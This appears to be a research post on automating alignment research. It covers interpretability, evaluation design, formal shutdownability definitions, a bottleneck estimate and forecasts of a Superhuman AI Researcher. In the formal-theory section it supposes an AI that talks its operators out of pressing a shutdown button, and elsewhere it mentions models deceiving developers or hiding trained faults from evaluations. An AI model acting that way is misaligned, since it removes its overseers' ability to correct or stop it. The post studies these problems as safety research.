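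An agent could now do nearly all the work of fixing a familiar fault in a small model, but people still have to decide whether an improvement is real when a model is about to be released.

### Interpretability by explanation and search

Interpretability includes some work that agents do well and some that they may not. To find out what one component of a model responds to, an agent can collect the passages that activate it most strongly and write an explanation, such as "apologies". A second model, given only the explanation, then predicts how active the component will be on new passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, with 1 for a perfect prediction.

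In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 for how well they predicted the neuron's activity, and most of the rest scored poorly. A more capable model would improve the explanations only up to a point, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and no short explanation fits them. Researchers have since turned to patterns of activity spread across many neurons, which are often easier to describe.

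A high-scoring explanation can still be wrong. If most of the apologies in the sample come from customer service emails, "apologies" and "customer service" will predict the component's activity about equally well. An agent can distinguish between them by testing the component on an apology between friends and a customer service email that contains no apology. It can also switch the component off and see whether the model stops apologising. These tests take minutes, so this work should be easier to automate than most science.

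Search could also be automated early. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents built one of their best methods by searching through a model's internal activity, and a server scored the result. An agent could run thousands of such searches for patterns related to deception or to a model noticing that it is being tested.

The main doubt is whether the explanations would add up to an understanding of the model. An agent could explain a million components correctly without showing whether the model would deceive its developers, because that may depend on how the components work together in a situation nobody has tried. Somebody has to decide which components matter and how much of the behaviour is still unexplained, which is much more like choosing a research direction than scoring an explanation.

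### Designing evaluations and choosing directions

By METR's standards, AI-designed evaluations have gone from clearly inadequate to borderline in about a year. If they become good enough, they would affect alignment research more than automating any of the work above, because agents can already improve a score once somebody has given them one that measures the right thing.

Part of this work may be easier to check than it looks, because researchers could train one model to have a fault and another not to, then see whether a new evaluation distinguishes between them. An agent could repeat this for hundreds of evaluation designs and discard those that fail. The same method would show whether an evaluation still detects the fault after researchers train the model to hide it. It wouldn't show whether planted faults resemble those that arise by accident, or whether the fault was worth testing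 for.

Choosing a research direction gives even less feedback, because a researcher who picks one project seldom finds out how the others would have gone. Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time on high-level planning but considered it crucial to a project's productivity, so a time-based measure of automation could understate the importance of planning.

There is some evidence that models can help choose research directions. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. An agent with this skill could avoid many wasted experiments. But in alignment research, the idea with the better benchmark score may be the less important one. Researchers also have to decide when to give up on a direction, and the agents in the shadow evaluation did this badly.

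Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether this is changing inside a company by comparing how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people. Managers who trust an agent's taste will let it use more. This would be better evidence than a staff survey, although managers can be wrong too.

### Conceptual work, safety cases and formal theory

Conceptual work and safety cases come last because they have the weakest checks. Agents can help with parts of them, for example by finding objections to an argument or checking that a cited experiment exists. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about correlated errors applies most directly here, since the final judgment combines many uncertain results.

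Formal theory seems at first to be an exception. Some alignment researchers try to define properties such as honesty or willingness to be shut down mathematically, and then prove that a system would have them. Judging by the results of 2026, AI would probably be very good at the proofs, and Lean could check them, so this might become one of the fastest-moving parts of the field.

The difficulty is in the definitions. Suppose a theorist wants to define an AI that lets people switch it off, and requires that for every action *a* available to the system,

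*P*(system shuts down | people press the button, *a*) = 1

An AI might find a design that satisfies this definition and prove that it does in a million lines of Lean. But the definition only covers what happens after people press the button, so a system that talked its operators out of ever pressing it would still satisfy the definition.

The theorist could add that no action may change the probability that people press the button:

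*P*(people press the button | *a*) = *P*(people press the button)

That rules out the manipulation, but it also rules out warning the operators about a dangerous fault, because an honest warning would make them more likely to press it. The theorist could try to distinguish honest influence from manipulation, but that is roughly the problem the definition was supposed to avoid. Lean could verify the proofs for every version without revealing that the definitions were wrong.

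Mathematicians didn't have this problem with the Riemann hypothesis, because they had agreed for over a century on what it says and experts had vetted the formal statement before the proof existed. In alignment, finding the right statement to prove may be most of the work. By Epoch's rule, formal theory should therefore count as two tasks, with proving a given statement near the top of the order and finding the right statement near the bottom.

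An AI could still help with the definitions by searching for systems that satisfy them but behave badly, such as the system that talks its operators out of pressing the button. A person can usually recognise a good counterexample on sight, but a long search that finds none doesn't prove that the definition is right.

### One researcher's week

Suppose an alignment researcher's 40-hour week looks like this:

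- 16 hours writing and fixing experiment code
- 6 hours running known evaluations and audits
- 4 hours on training fixes and interpretability experiments
- 5 hours designing new evaluations
- 5 hours choosing what to do next and interpreting results
- 4 hours on conceptual work and safety arguments

If AI makes the first three kinds of work ten times faster, those 26 hours shrink to 2.6. The other 14 hours stay the same, so the researcher finishes the week's work in 16.6 hours, about 2.4 times as fast. By the bottleneck formula, the overall speedup could never exceed 2.9, however fast the agents became. Making the three kinds of work twenty times faster would raise the overall speedup only to 2.6. Keeping them at ten times and making the design of evaluations ten times faster too would raise it to 3.3.

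The researcher also has to check what the agents did, and four hours of reviewing would lower the speedup from 2.4 to 1.9. This gives a company in a hurry a worrying incentive to skip the review.

If the researcher spent the saved time on more projects of the same kind, with no extra reviewing, about 34 of the 40 hours would go to evaluation design, choosing directions and conceptual work. A team in this position would want more people good at those things and fewer who are mainly good at writing code.

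The division of the week is invented, and real researchers differ a lot. Someone who mostly trains models might gain far more, and a theorist might gain almost nothing.

### Whether alignment would lag behind capabilities

Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. This difference probably doesn't matter much for the easiest parts of the work. An agent that can debug code for a faster optimiser can also debug code for a jailbreak test, so safety and capabilities researchers should get help with engineering at about the same time.

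Some alignment experiments may be quicker to automate than capabilities experiments. A run in the SDPO paper's science tests took about 48 times as much computing power as training a fix for a measured failure. Capabilities researchers also have to confirm that a promising idea still works at a large scale. If computing power is the main limit on AI research, alignment experiments that need little of it have an advantage, provided that results on small models carry over to large ones.

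The difference is larger at the end of the process. A company can make its models more capable much faster while AI automates only part of the research, and METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic has done so. But a safety case holds up only if every part of it does. If it depends on five judgments, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 77%. If AI made three of them practically certain to be right, that chance would rise to only 90%, because the other two would each still have a 95% chance.

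Alignment research would probably be fully automated later than capabilities research, even if much of its daily work is automated just as early. There is hardly any direct evidence for this, because companies publish little about how much AI helps different teams. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track these differences with staff surveys and separate tests of safety and capabilities research. A developer could also apply Epoch's scale to both safety and capabilities teams every few months.

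Automating AI research could also narrow or widen what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight people achieve. It could narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs, developers can monitor them more continuously than human researchers would accept, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. It could widen the gap because agents produce more work to check, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. The outcome depends partly on how companies use the time they save, since using it to make more capable models would also increase the need for oversight.

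Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. Publishing all three would help show whether oversight is keeping up, especially if outsiders could verify the figures, as Anthropic plans.

### What the workshop couldn't settle

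Participants with strong views at the CSET workshop mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced AI. The other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that people often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works, and describe four of them:

- In an explosion, AI automates more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and obstacles that look hard at first soon fall.
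- In a fizzle, AI also automates more and more, but each improvement takes so much more effort than the last that progress levels off.
- In the Amdahl's law picture, some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else, as in the researcher's week.
- In the expanding pie picture, people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do.

There are already some signs that AI progress is creating new work in alignment research. As models saturated old tests, METR needed longer and more open-ended ones, and now that agents can train away measured faults, choosing the right measurements matters more. But people will keep this new work only as long as AI can't do it, so the same signs could also appear early in an intelligence explosion.

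Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a basic limit, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon improve. When AI automates another task, people who expect fast progress see a sign that it will continue, but skeptics can reply that the task was unusually easy to describe and assess.

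The cases in the first table seem to support the slow side's reply, since most of the successes could be checked quickly. But METR's evaluation-design task had no quick check, and models improved at it a lot within a year. If that improvement continues, it would be hard to dismiss as progress on tasks that are easy to assess.

The workshop's report ranks research tasks in four levels, from engineering through conducting experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership. When the report came out in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations now test ideation and, on a small scale, running a whole project. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to advance from one level to the next, because data on the top level may appear only shortly before full automation. These measurements would be a weaker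 guide for alignment research, where people may disagree about whether AI has reached a level.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

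In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

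They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the current speedup | February 2027, or later if the runs also match a smaller speedup in May 2026 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
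| Extending Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on the same sources, METR's estimate and Anthropic's own data. If AI is speeding up Anthropic less than METR estimates, several of the dates would change together. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

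The November figures also depend on how far one estimate should change a forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In their August model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. They concluded that the model had been too slow, which is reasonable, but such a surprising result should also raise some doubt about the estimate. METR itself wouldn't have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3.

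Cotra and Mowshowitz read the same report in a similar way. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but mentions bottlenecks and mistaken estimates as reasons it might not happen. Both extrapolations assume that the trend continues through the hardest tasks, which the CSET workshop participants who expected slower progress would dispute.

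None of these forecasts gives a separate date for alignment research. Lifland and colleagues judge that companies aren't on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, so they evidently expect one to arrive before the problem is solved. Their definition allows this, since a company might prefer AI researchers because they produce better models faster, even if it couldn't tell whether their safety cases were sound. If the forecast is right, AI could be handling nearly all the experiment code, audits and measured fixes by the end of 2027, and people would have only about a year to find out whether they could trust it with the rest.
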